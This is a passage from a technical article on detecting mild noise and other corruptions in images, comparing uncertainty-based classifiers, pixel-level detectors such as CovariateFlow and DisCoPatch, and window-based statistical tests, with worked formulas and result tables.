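EDL adds one to the evidence for each class, which can make easy images look doubtful. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, which introduced DAEDL, gives the example of a ten-class network that finds evidence of 10 for one class and none for the others. That class gets a probability of 11/20, or 0.55, so a clear image of a frog would have an uncertainty score of 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. Because the score is already this high without noise, noise can't raise it as much.

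DAEDL drops the added one and multiplies the logits by a factor between 0 and 1. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and computes the factor from the log density of the new image under these distributions. The factor rises linearly from 0 at the lowest log density among the training images to 1 at the highest. If the training values run from −400 to −200, an image at −220 gets a factor of 0.9. The logits (5, 2, 1) then become (4.5, 1.8, 0.9), and the uncertainty score rises from 0.064 to 0.086. A factor of 0.5 would raise it to 0.264. The correction therefore adds little uncertainty for an image whose features are only slightly unusual.

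The softmax, EDL, I-EDL and DAEDL figures first appeared in the DAEDL paper. The DAPPr paper gives the same values to the second decimal place and credits them to the 2025 paper that introduced F-EDL. *GEM-FI* (Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò, 2026) has a third table with these values. All three tables evidently report the same training runs, so their agreement is not a replication.

### New classes are easier to detect

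The same networks detect unfamiliar images much better when those images show new classes. The DAEDL paper reports AUPRs of 84.3% for EDL, 85.4% for I-EDL and 88.2% for DAEDL when the unfamiliar images are the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100, where chance is also 50%. Each is more than ten points above the same method's result at the strongest corruption level.

According to the paper, corrupted images are hard to flag because they lie close to the training data, whereas images of new classes lie far enough away that even a crude measure of distance can pick them out. A rough calculation for Gaussian noise supports this. Noise with σ = 0.04, the mildest level in CIFAR-10-C, moves a photograph with 3,072 colour values by about 0.04 × √3,072 = 2.2 units. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, two unrelated photographs are typically 0.25 × √(2 × 3,072) = 19.6 units apart. Mild noise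 therefore moves a photograph by about a ninth of the typical distance between two unrelated photographs.

DAEDL accounts for an image's distance from the training images, yet at severity 1 it gains only 1.5 points over softmax. The proof that its uncertainty grows with this distance requires a network with residual blocks, which add a layer's input to its output. The CIFAR-10 experiments used VGG-16, which has no residual blocks.

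### From AUROC to a catch rate

AUROC and AUPR describe a ranking, but an operator needs to know how many noisy images will raise an alarm. A simple model gives a first estimate. Suppose that clean and noisy scores both follow bell curves of equal width, and that their means differ by d standard deviations. The difference between a random noisy score and a random clean one then has mean d and standard deviation √2. The noisy image scores higher whenever this difference is positive, so

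AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At a 5% false-alarm rate the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the clean mean, and the share of noisy images above it is Φ(d − 1.645).

| AUROC | Separation d | Noisy images caught at 5% false alarms | False alarms when catching 95% (FPR95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.56 | 0.21 | 8% | 92% |
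| 0.65 | 0.54 | 14% | 86% |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 24% | 76% |
| 0.85 | 1.47 | 43% | 57% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 75% | 25% |

An AUROC of 0.56 is nearly useless for judging a single image. A threshold that flags 50 out of 1,000 clean images flags only 76 out of 1,000 noisy ones. If one image in ten is noisy, a flag raises the probability that the image is noisy from 10% to 14%. Lowering the threshold to catch half of the noisy images would also flag 42% of the clean ones.

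Under this model with equal groups, AUPR and AUROC stay within about a percentage point of each other over the range in the first table. At severity 1, the softmax AUPR of 56.4% corresponds to d = 0.26, an AUROC of 0.57 and a catch rate of 8%, while the best method would catch about 10%. At severity 5, softmax would catch about 26% and DAPPr about 33%, so even strong corruption would usually go undetected in a single image.

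Real scores do not follow bell curves of equal width, so the formula can be far off. In the test on house numbers by Sarhangzadeh and colleagues, the ensemble had an AUROC of 91.9% and an FPR95 of 14.7%, whereas the formula predicts 37%. Dropout had an AUROC of 84.2% and an FPR95 of 27.1%, whereas the formula predicts 59%. Experimenters should therefore report the catch rate at a stated false-alarm rate as well as the AUROC.

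### Clean images already differ in difficulty

How well uncertainty scores separate noisy images from clean ones depends on how much the clean scores vary, as well as on how much the noise changes them. A clean photograph of a frog half hidden in leaves may score higher than a noisy photograph of a frog in the open.

If the detector had a clean copy of each photograph, it could cancel the variation in scores caused by content. Suppose clean and noisy scores have a correlation of 0.9 across photographs, and noise raises the average score by 0.21 standard deviations. The noisy version then scores higher than its own clean version in 68% of cases, but higher than a random clean photograph in only 56%. A single-image detector has no clean copy, so it can't tell whether noise or content caused a high score.

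The usual threshold makes mild noise even harder to flag. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an image is flagged only if it scores above 95% of clean images. The evidential classifiers in the first table get between 8% and 16% of clean test images wrong, and wrong predictions tend to have high scores. To be flagged, a mildly noisy image must therefore score about as high as the clean images that the classifier gets wrong.

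If fewer clean images are difficult for a classifier, it might detect corruption better, and the six evidential methods roughly fit this pattern. Ranking them by accuracy on clean images, from 83.6% for EDL to 92.0% for DAPPr, gives the same order as ranking them by AUPR at severity 1, except that F-EDL and DAPPr swap places. This is weak evidence, because there are only six methods, their training differs in many ways, and some accuracy figures come from other training runs.

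Results on handwritten digits, which vary much less than photographs, are consistent with this. In the DAEDL paper's test on MNIST-C, a set of corrupted digits with one fixed severity per corruption, softmax reaches an AUPR of 78.5% and DAEDL reaches 92.4%. The corruptions differ from those in CIFAR-10-C, so differences in AUPR between the two datasets can't be attributed to the clean images alone.

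### Mild noise changes few decisions

The softmax formula also makes mild noise harder to flag. For a classifier with two classes, one minus the maximum probability equals 1/(1 + exp(m)), where the margin m is the larger logit minus the smaller one. The table shows how this value changes if noise lowers every margin by 1.

| Clean margin | Clean score | Noisy score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.0009 |
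| 4 | 0.018 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

With the alarm threshold at 0.25, noise triggers new alarms only for images with clean margins between 1.1 and 2.1, a narrow band near the decision boundary where the classifier is almost undecided between two classes. Images with larger margins still score below the threshold, and those with smaller margins already scored above it without noise.

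Using the margin itself as the score would reveal the change in confident images but wouldn't improve detection, because both scores rank the images in the same order and so have the same AUROC. If margins have a standard deviation of 4 among clean images, a drop of 1 gives d = 0.25 and, for normally distributed margins, an AUROC of 0.57.

Random noise also does not lower every margin. If the score u changes smoothly with the image x, and the noise σε is weak, then

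u(x + σε) ≈ u(x) + σ g·ε + ½σ² εᵀHε

where g is the vector of first derivatives of u and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The term with g is as likely to be negative as positive, and over many draws of noise it averages to zero. What remains is an average change of ½σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of H. An individual score therefore moves up or down in proportion to σ, while the average changes only in proportion to σ².

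For weak enough noise, halving σ thus halves the random movements but cuts the average change to a quarter. The weakest noise Rabanser and colleagues used is a tenth as strong as severity 1 in CIFAR-10-C, so it would produce about a hundredth of severity 1's average change if the approximation held up to that level. The approximation ignores clipping and breaks down once the noise is strong enough to push many images across a decision boundary.

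### A limit when most scores stay the same

If noise changes the scores of only a fraction e of images, the share of noisy images that any threshold on the score can catch is at most e plus the false-alarm rate. This is because a noisy image above the threshold either has a changed score or would have raised a false alarm when clean. If e is 10% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, a detector can catch at most 15% of noisy images.

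A similar argument limits the AUROC. In the best case, every changed score rises above all clean scores, so the changed images win every comparison and contribute e. The remaining share, 1 − e, keep their clean scores. They do best if the changed images were originally the lowest-scoring ones, because the unchanged images then occupy the top 1 − e of the clean ranking. On average they beat a share (1 + e)/2 of the clean images. Adding the two parts gives

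AUROC ≤ e + (1 − e)(1 + e)/2 = ½ + e − e²/2

If noise changes the scores of 10% of the images, the AUROC can be at most 0.595. An AUROC of 0.75 requires noise to change the scores of at least 29% of the images.

The best case is unrealistic for mild noise because it requires large changes in the scores of the images the classifier was most certain about. In the next table, e is still 0.1 and every changed score still rises above all clean ones, but which images change varies.

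| Images whose scores change | AUROC | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The 10% with the lowest clean scores | 0.595 | 15% |
| A random 10% | 0.550 | 14.5% |
| The 10% with the highest clean scores | 0.505 | 10% |

The last row is the most realistic because mild noise mostly affects images near a decision boundary, which already have high uncertainty scores. In that row, the AUROC is almost exactly at chance, even though a tenth of the images now score higher than any clean image. The catch rate is still twice the false-alarm rate, but the AUROC does not reflect this.

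Real noise changes almost every score a little, so the limit does not apply exactly. It remains a good approximation if these small changes are increases about as often as decreases, as the argument about weak noise suggests. A small but consistent rise would make the approximation worse, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. An increase from 0.0003 to 0.0009 can affect AUROC as much as one from 0.1 to 0.3.

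### Robustness against sensitivity

Noise is harder to detect from a classifier's uncertainty scores when the classifier handles noise well. Some developers add noisy copies of the training images to the training set, with their original labels. The usual training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class, so the loss is 0.11 for the clean frog (p = 0.90) and 0.60 for the noisy one (p = 0.55). Training reduces the loss by raising p on the noisy copy, which lowers its uncertainty score. If the classifier gave both versions of each image the same probabilities, the AUROC of any score computed from those probabilities would be exactly 0.5, however strong the noise.

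This argument implies that training on noise should weaken detection of that noise, but not by how much. The *GEM-FI* results offer some indirect evidence. GEM-FI combines several evidential output layers and adds a learned signal meant to lower confidence on unfamiliar images. GEM-CORE and GEM-MIX are simpler versions. The table compares them with DAEDL.

| Method | Accuracy, clean images | AUPR against CIFAR-100 | AUPR at severity 2 |
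|---|---|---|---|
| DAEDL | 91.1% | 88.2% | 63.2% |
| GEM-CORE | 93.3% | 89.4% | 58.1% |
| GEM-MIX | 93.3% | 85.0% | 57.5% |
| GEM-FI | 93.8% | 90.3% | 59.4% |

GEM-FI is more accurate than DAEDL on clean images and better at detecting new classes, but worse at detecting mild corruption. All three GEM versions also score below plain softmax, which reaches 61.9% at severity 2. Mohammed and colleagues explain that a mildly corrupted image can still contain enough evidence for the right class to keep the model confident. They did not design the method to react to such gradual changes.

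Parts of GEM-FI's design probably make mild noise harder to flag. One term in its training loss lowers the entropy of predictions on normal images, and another penalises output layers that react strongly to small changes in their logits. The researchers also show that, under smoothness assumptions about the network's parts, predictions for two nearby images differ by at most a constant times the distance between the images. This protects against erratic predictions but also limits how far mild noise can move the score.

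The comparison does not isolate robustness, because the GEM models use a ResNet-18 and the DAEDL figures come from a VGG-16. High accuracy on clean images does not guarantee high accuracy on corrupted ones. Mohammed and colleagues also describe the corrupted images as the positive class, whereas clean images are the positive class in the table that contains the older figures.

The choice of which images count as positives can affect AUPR even when the clean and noisy groups are the same size. Suppose a random tenth of the noisy images' scores rise above all the clean ones and the rest stay the same. The AUPR is then 60% with noisy images as positives and 53% with clean images as positives. The convention in *GEM-FI* gives the higher figure in this example, so it would not explain the low results, but the effect could differ for other score distributions.

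A direct test would be to train the same network architecture with and without noisy images and compare accuracy and AUROC at every severity. The test should include a type of noise absent from training, since Geirhos and colleagues found that training on one type may not help with another. A monitor could therefore lose sensitivity to the noise used in training but remain sensitive to other types.

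An operator who installs a more robust classifier may get better warnings of wrong predictions, as Averly and Chao's results suggest, but fewer warnings of noise. The alarm rate can therefore drop after the upgrade even if the camera's images are just as noisy, so the operator needs to measure the response curve again.

### Whether a missed mild shift matters

Missing the noise may do no harm if the classifier is still right about the noisy images, depending on what the operator counts as harm. The two-class example supports this for single images. If noise changes every margin by at most 1, it can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one only when the clean margin was below 1. The new margin is then below 1 too, so the uncertainty score is at least 0.27. A threshold of 0.25 therefore catches every new error, even though it misses most of the noisy images.

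Those images already had scores of at least 0.27 when they were clean, so the alarms protect against errors but don't show whether an image is noisy. This protection depends on noise never moving a margin far, and it would fail if noise made the classifier confidently wrong on even a few images.

Missing mild noise matters more when the operator is responsible for a whole stream of images. A fall in accuracy from 94.0% to 93.5% can't be seen in any single prediction, but across a million images a day, it adds 5,000 errors. A small drop in overall accuracy can also hide a large drop in a rare class. If one image in 100 shows a cracked part and accuracy on those images drops from 90% to 60%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points.

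Slow drift is hard to detect if the operator keeps replacing the reference set with recent images. Suppose a sensor gradually deteriorates, raising the average score by 0.05 standard deviations a month. Comparing each month with the one before gives an AUROC of only 0.51. After 20 months the average score is one standard deviation above its original value, but only a comparison with the original reference set would show this, with an AUROC of 0.76.

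Mild noise may also be the first stage of a fault that gets worse. Under the normal model, the softmax score flags 8% of images at severity 1 and 26% at severity 5, with a 5% false alarm rate. If the operator waits until single images regularly raise alarms, the classifier may already be making many more mistakes, and replacing the sensor takes more time.

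## Detectors that look at pixels and early features

Mild noise changes almost every pixel, even though it may hardly change a classifier's uncertainty score. A detector that examines the pixels directly may therefore detect noise that has little effect on the classifier. However, clean photographs also contain fine detail, such as fur or gravel, which can resemble noise.

### Noise in the pixel residuals

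Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so the surrounding values roughly predict each colour value. The residual is the difference between the actual and predicted values. Noise makes residuals larger because the surrounding pixels contain no information about it.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 residuals, one for each colour value. If these are independent and normally distributed, their variance has a relative standard error of √(2/3,072), or about 2.6%. Noise that raises the variance by 10% then shifts it by almost four standard errors in a single image, so a detector would catch about 99% of noisy images at a 5% false-alarm rate.

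Even very weak noise would noticeably raise the variance of the residuals. If the clean residuals have a standard deviation of 0.05 on the 0–1 scale, their variance is 0.0025. Ignoring the noise in the predicted values, noise with σ = 0.016 would raise this variance by 10%, and the mildest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, with σ = 0.04, would raise it by 64%.

This calculation is valid only if the image's residual variance before the noise is known. A clean photograph of gravel may have a larger residual variance than a noisy photograph of the sky. Suppose the standard deviation of this variance across clean photographs is half its mean. A 10% rise then shifts the mean by 0.2 standard deviations, and the AUROC is 0.56. Noise with σ = 0.04 gives an AUROC of 0.82, and the detector flags about 36% of noisy images at a 5% false-alarm rate. Residuals in real photographs are also correlated, which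 increases the standard error, but differences in texture are the larger problem.

### Estimating the noise level

Engineers have long tried to measure the noise level σ from a single image by separating noise from texture. *Noise-Level Estimation from Single Color Image Using Correlations Between Textures* (2019) describes the problem as ill-posed because no method can separate the two completely. For example, subtracting a blurred copy of the image leaves some texture along with the noise, so the estimate is often too high.

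One remedy is to use only the smoothest parts of the image. If a patch of sky has a clean residual variance of 0.0001, noise with σ = 0.04 raises it to 0.0017, which is 17 times as high. Even 100 residuals are enough to detect such a change.

*An Image Noise Level Estimation Based on Tensor T-Product* (2025) explains a more refined version. The method cuts the image into small patches and calculates how their pixel values vary together. The eigenvalues of the resulting covariance matrix measure the variance along different directions. Texture varies along only some of these directions, while independent noise adds σ² to all of them, so

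smallest eigenvalue of noisy patches = smallest eigenvalue of clean patches + σ²

For weakly textured patches, the clean value is close to zero. A smallest eigenvalue of 0.0016 therefore gives an estimate of σ = 0.04.

Noise estimates based on the smallest eigenvalue can be too low, partly because the smallest of many measured eigenvalues tends to fall below the true value. A constant error doesn't affect a detector, because it compares the estimate with those for clean images. A more serious problem is that the method assumes independent noise at each pixel. Resizing and JPEG compression make the noise in neighbouring pixels correlated, which makes the estimate unreliable.

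*Noise-Level Estimation from Single Color Image Using Correlations Between Textures* compares colours instead. Texture tends to be similar in the red, green and blue values, and the method assumes that the noise in each is independent. If the texture is identical in red and green, subtracting one from the other removes it and leaves noise with variance 2σ², where σ² is the noise variance in each colour. The independence assumption suits the Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, which is drawn separately for each colour.

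### The likelihood of fine detail

Another approach is to learn how much fine detail to expect in each part of a photograph. Viviers and colleagues do this with CovariateFlow, which they trained only on clean images. It works in three steps:

1. It blurs the image x with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is one pixel. The blurred copy, x_L, contains the low frequencies, meaning broad shapes and gradual changes. Subtracting it from the image leaves the high frequencies, x_H, which include edges, fine texture and noise.
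2. It estimates how likely the fine detail is, given the blurred copy.
3. It calculates how far this likelihood, and the size of its gradient, lie from their usual values.

The second step uses a normalizing flow, a network that converts its input into numbers z with a simple distribution, usually a bell curve. Every operation is reversible, so the network can calculate an exact probability density:

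log p(x_H | x_L) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x_H)|

The first term is high when z is near the centre of the bell curve. The second term corrects for how much the network stretches or compresses the space of images. The network receives x_L at each main stage, so it can allow for more fine detail in fur than in sky.

The gradient measures how quickly the log-likelihood changes when the pixels change. For both the log-likelihood and the gradient, the detector subtracts the mean for clean images, divides by the standard deviation and takes the absolute value, then adds the two results. An image with a log-likelihood three standard deviations below the mean and a gradient two standard deviations below its mean gets a score of 5.

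Giving the network the blurred copy mattered more than isolating the fine detail. On CIFAR-10-C, the average AUROC was 67.8% for a flow trained on whole images, 65.5% for one trained on the high frequencies alone, and 74.9% for the full method.

### Opposite errors on noise and blur

The detector needs both likelihoods and gradients because each fails on different corruptions. Images with low likelihoods or large gradients count as suspicious. The table gives CovariateFlow's AUROC in percent on CIFAR-10-C.

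| Corruption and score | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, likelihood | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian noise, gradient | 7.0 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gaussian noise, combined | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Gaussian blur, likelihood | 42.1 | 16.4 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| Gaussian blur, gradient | 56.1 | 75.9 | 81.0 | 84.6 | 89.5 |
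| Gaussian blur, combined | 50.1 | 69.4 | 77.3 | 82.7 | 89.4 |

Likelihood detects Gaussian noise almost perfectly even at severity 1, so the noise is easy to find in the pixels regardless of how it affects a classifier. But blurred images usually have higher likelihoods than clean ones, so a detector that flags low likelihoods tends to miss them. The gradient has the opposite problem and tends to flag blurred images but miss noisy ones.

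A blurred image can have a high likelihood because the most probable outcome need not be typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Anyone who saw that sequence would suspect a different coin, because typical sequences have about 60 heads. Similarly, the most probable outcome at each pixel may be very little fine detail, but a whole photograph without fine detail is unusual. Researchers call an image typical if its likelihood is close to the usual value, and some use a small gradient as a sign of typicality.

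An AUROC near zero still means that the score separates the two groups, only in the wrong direction. The combined score makes use of this by measuring distance from the mean in either direction. However, ignoring the direction makes mild shifts harder to detect. If a score is normally distributed with the same spread for clean and shifted images, and its one-sided AUROC is a, then using its distance from the clean mean gives

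two-sided AUROC = a² + (1 − a)²

The formula turns a one-sided AUROC of 0.60 into 0.52 and one of 0.95 into 0.905. Applied to the likelihood's results on blur, it gives 51%, 73%, 81%, 86% and 92%, each within four points of the combined score. Viviers and colleagues therefore recommend using likelihood alone when an operator expects only noise, and the combined score when the type of corruption is unknown.

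Computing the likelihood alone is also faster, taking 22.5 milliseconds per image compared with 59.6 for the combined score, which needs a second pass through the network to calculate the gradient. CovariateFlow has fewer than a million parameters.

### Results across corruption types

Averages over many corruptions are much lower than the results for Gaussian noise. The next table gives the combined score's AUROC in percent. ImageNet200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, here with 64 × 64 pixel images.

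| Test images | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, all 19 corruptions | 65.9 | 72.9 | 75.5 | 78.6 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet200-C, all 15 corruptions | 64.2 | 64.7 | 74.6 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| ImageNet200-C, Gaussian noise only | 51.7 | 42.2 | 89.9 | 95.7 | 97.9 |

These averages depend strongly on the mix of corruptions. At severity 1 of CIFAR-10-C, CovariateFlow's AUROC is about 99% for each of the four noise types but averages about 56% over the other 15 corruption types. It therefore detects mild noise in these images very well, but detects most other mild corruptions hardly better than chance.

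On ImageNet200-C, it misses even Gaussian noise at severities 1 and 2. Likelihood alone does no better at severity 1. Its AUROC there is 29.3%, which means the noisy images tend to have higher likelihoods than the clean ones. Likelihood from GLOW, an older normalizing flow that models the whole image, reaches 65.6% on the same noise.

Image preparation may explain part of this failure. At severity 1, CovariateFlow's likelihood has an AUROC below 50% for all 15 corruption types. For brightness it is 24.8%, compared with 57.0% on CIFAR-10-C, even though a slight change in brightness should remove little fine detail. Extra JPEG compression of the corrupted files could have made them smoother than the clean ones. Shrinking the images after adding noise would also weaken the noise, with σ falling from 0.08 to about 0.023 when going from 224 to 64 pixels.

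### Batch statistics from one image

*DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025), a second pixel-based detector, compares many small patches of the same photograph. It relies on batch normalization, which subtracts a feature's mean over a batch of inputs and divides by its standard deviation. A trained network normally uses averages from training for this step, but DisCoPatch calculates new statistics from 64 random patches of the image under test. Noise or blur across the whole photograph affects all the patches and so changes these statistics.

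Its training requires no corrupted photographs. One network reconstructs real patches and generates artificial ones, and a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish both from real patches. Reconstructions usually lack fine detail, and generated patches often have abnormal fine detail, so the discriminator learns to reject patches with too little or too much of it. Detection uses only the discriminator and averages its scores over the 64 patches.

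The table compares DisCoPatch with three detectors that use a classifier's features or logits. The figures are AUROCs in percent on ImageNet-C.

| Detector and corruption | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNGuide with a ResNet-50, Gaussian noise | 66.2 | 74.4 | 84.9 | 93.8 | 98.6 |
| FDBD, Gaussian noise | 71.4 | 79.2 | 88.5 | 95.5 | 99.0 |
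| RankFeat, Gaussian noise | 87.8 | 91.1 | 94.4 | 96.9 | 98.7 |
| DisCoPatch, Gaussian noise | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| DisCoPatch, all 19 corruptions | 96.5 | 97.2 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 97.4 |

DisCoPatch leads the classifier-based detectors by at least 12 points at severity 1, but they catch up under strong noise. DisCoPatch's overall average is 97.2% in the detailed results, although the paper's abstract gives 95.5%. Using batch statistics clearly helped, since the average fell to 86.2% and 78.5% when Caetano and colleagues replaced batch normalization with two alternatives. The number of patches mattered less, since four patches gave 93.0%. Detection with 64 patches took 1.56 milliseconds per image.

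DisCoPatch's strong results at severity 1 may not be due to corruption alone. The clean images came from a collection already sized at 256 × 256 pixels, while the corrupted ones came from the released ImageNet-C files, which are 224 pixels wide and have extra JPEG compression. The researchers resized the images to 256 pixels before testing, which smoothed fine detail in the corrupted ones. DisCoPatch is designed to detect such differences.

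Two results are consistent with this concern. The average AUROC rises by only 0.9 points between the mildest and strongest corruption, and even a mild change in brightness gives an AUROC of 91.4%. If DisCoPatch also flagged clean images prepared in the same way as the corrupted ones, part of its apparent success would come from detecting how the files were prepared.

### Distances in early layers

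Noise should be easier to detect in the early layers of an image network because they respond to edges and textures, while later layers respond more to objects. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with object detectors, which are networks that locate and label several objects in an image.

The first test measured the distance between an image's features and the average features of clean training images, without any special training. With a mix of corruptions at severity 1, the AUROC was 53.8% for the last selected layer and 63.6% for six layers together. Including earlier layers helped, but plain distances still missed most mild corruption.

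Their main method learns a better measure of distance. A small extra network combines features from several layers into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. To train it, the researchers degrade two different photographs with the same sequence of operations, such as blur followed by noise. The network learns to give these photographs similar embeddings and to separate them from photographs with other degradations. The embeddings therefore depend more on image quality than on content. The researchers call the resulting arrangement a degradation manifold.

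The final score is one minus the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and the average clean embedding. It is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The table gives AUROCs in percent for several methods on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes.

| Method | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
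| Object detector's confidence (RetinaNet) | 52.9 | 56.9 | 61.5 | 69.7 | 77.7 |
| Plain feature distance, last layer | 53.8 | 55.0 | 57.4 | 62.7 | 64.8 |
| Plain feature distance, six layers | 63.6 | 68.2 | 74.9 | 77.8 | 80.4 |
| BRISQUE, a pixel-based quality score | 74.7 | 78.6 | 79.1 | 81.4 | 82.5 |
| Classifier trained on clean and degraded images | 85.4 | 85.9 | 86.4 | 88.6 | 90.2 |
| Degradation manifold (YOLOv10-m) | 88.6 | 89.7 | 89.8 | 95.3 | 97.1 |

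At a 5% false-alarm rate, the degradation manifold flags 74% of images at severity 1 and 91% at severity 5, compared with 10% and 47% for the object detector's confidence. BRISQUE, which has no access to the object detector, outperforms both plain feature distances at every severity, so simple pixel statistics contain much of the evidence of corruption.

Unlike CovariateFlow and DisCoPatch, the degradation manifold was trained on corrupted images. The corruptions included noise, blur, compression and changes of colour and contrast, though the test used different formulas and settings. So its AUROC of about 99.9% for Gaussian noise at every severity doesn't show that it can detect an unfamiliar kind of fault. The classifier in the table, trained on the same images and degradations, came within about three points of it at severity 1. Much of the manifold's advantage over plain feature distance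 therefore comes from training on degraded images.

Real weather is a harder test. The method separated dense fog from clear conditions in road scenes with an AUROC of 77.4%, or 81.5% when training included synthetic weather. For light snow in another dataset, adding synthetic weather to training raised the AUROC from 51.3% to 81.0%. Operators who can anticipate the likely faults should therefore include them in training.

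Becker and colleagues kept the monitoring network separate from the object detector because the two tasks conflict. Training the detector's own layers only to distinguish degradations made it much less accurate at finding objects. Training them for both tasks together still reduced accuracy, but by less. The separate monitor leaves the detector unchanged and adds about 4.4% to the average processing time.

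### Alarms about harmless changes

A detector that catches almost all mild noise will also flag many images that the classifier handles well, which helps an operator who monitors the camera but not one who monitors the predictions. Becker and colleagues compared the AUROC for detecting each of 120 conditions (24 types of degradation at five severities) with the relative drop in the object detector's accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.85, so conditions that were easier to detect generally did more damage. The linear correlation was only 0.41. Once the AUROC is close to 100%, it can hardly rise further, but the damage can still vary widely.

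The size of the score may also be a poor guide to severity, even when an operator can trust the alarm as a sign of noise. The monitor detected Gaussian noise almost perfectly at every level, but the average distance from the clean embedding tended to fall as severity rose, with a rank correlation of −0.90.

An estimate of the noise level σ is more useful if the operator knows the type of noise. Suppose tests on labelled images show that a classifier loses one percentage point of accuracy at σ = 0.02 and five points at σ = 0.06. An operator who tolerates a loss of five points can set the alarm at an estimated σ of 0.06. Replacing the classifier requires a new threshold but not a new detector. The threshold would not be valid for blur or for noise that varies across the image.

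Sensitivity to fine detail also causes alarms after routine changes. A new camera, a different JPEG setting or another resizing method can alter the pixels without harming the predictions. Becker and colleagues note that a change of camera may require recalibration. An operator can recalibrate by collecting new clean images after each change and resetting the threshold, provided the new camera isn't already faulty.

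## Pooling images: how many are needed at each noise level

Even if an uncertainty score can hardly separate one mildly noisy image from a clean one, averaging it over a window of many images can still reveal the noise. Averaging largely cancels out differences in difficulty between images while preserving the rise in the score caused by noise.

### Sample size for a mean test

The simplest window detector averages the scores of n images and raises an alarm if the average is too high. Suppose that clean scores have a standard deviation of 1, that noise raises their mean by d, and that a large reference set gives the clean mean almost exactly. The average of n independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so at a 5% false-alarm rate the threshold lies 1.645/√n above the clean mean. The probability that a noisy window exceeds it is

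power = Φ(d√n − 1.645)

For 80% power, d√n must equal 1.645 + 0.842, which gives

n = 6.18/d²

A single-image AUROC of 0.56 corresponds to d = 0.21 under the normal model. A detector with this separation catches 8% of single noisy images, 17% of 10-image windows, 69% of 100-image windows and 80% of 136-image windows. The next table gives the window sizes needed for other separations, and for lower rates of false alarms and misses.

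| Single-image AUROC | Separation d | Images for 80% power at 5% false alarms | Images for 95% power at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | about 4,900 | about 12,500 |
| 0.56 | 0.21 | 136 | 346 |
| 0.65 | 0.54 | 21 | 54 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 7 | 18 |
| 0.85 | 1.47 | 3 | 8 |

Halving the separation quadruples the number of images. The softmax results on CIFAR-10-C in the earlier table of seven methods therefore translate into very different window sizes. Converting the AUPRs to d with the same normal model gives these estimates:

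| Severity | Separation d | Images for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | about 90 |
| 2 | 0.47 | about 28 |
| 3 | 0.63 | about 16 |
| 4 | 0.78 | about 10 |
| 5 | 1.00 | about 6 |

These figures describe an average over 19 corruption types. A corruption with half the average separation would need four times as many images, and one that does not affect the score could not be detected at any window size.

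How long it takes to collect 90 images depends on the camera. A video camera needs a few seconds, while a camera that takes one picture an hour needs almost four days. Video frames are far from independent, because a difficult scene stays difficult for many frames. If the correlation between the scores of two frames is 0.9 for neighbours, 0.9² at a distance of two frames and so on, 19 frames carry about as much information about the average score as one independent image. The 136 images in the first table would then require about 2,600 frames. Rabanser and colleagues left correlated streams to future work. An operator can avoid much of the problem by scoring one frame a minute instead of every frame.

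Pooling also makes the test more sensitive to differences unrelated to noise. With 10,000 images, the mean test has 80% power to detect a separation of 0.025, equivalent to a single-image AUROC of 0.507. A slightly different mix of subjects could produce a change of that size. Beyond a certain window size, adding images mainly produces more alarms about harmless changes.

### Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on softmax outputs

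Rabanser and colleagues ran their window tests on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Their best method overall needs only an ordinary classifier, here a ResNet-18. It compares the ten softmax probabilities for images in the window with those for clean validation images, one class at a time.

The comparison uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each value v, the test computes the share of clean images and the share of window images whose probability for the class is at most v. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares over all v. Unlike a one-sided mean test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test responds to scores that fall or spread out as well as to scores that rise. Running ten tests increases the chance of a false alarm, so the method applies the Bonferroni correction and raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/10 = 0.005.

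This flexibility requires more images. With a large reference set, the largest difference must exceed about 1.73/√n to reach a p-value of 0.005. For a normally distributed score with d = 0.26, the expected difference is about 0.105, which reaches the threshold at roughly 270 images, three times as many as the mean test needs.

The table gives the detection rates for small (σ = 1), medium (σ = 10) and large (σ = 100) Gaussian noise. The medium level is close to severity 1 in CIFAR-10-C.

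| Noise | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 3% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Medium | 0% | 10% | 13% | 23% | 37% |
| Large | 17% | 53% | 63% | 87% | 100% |

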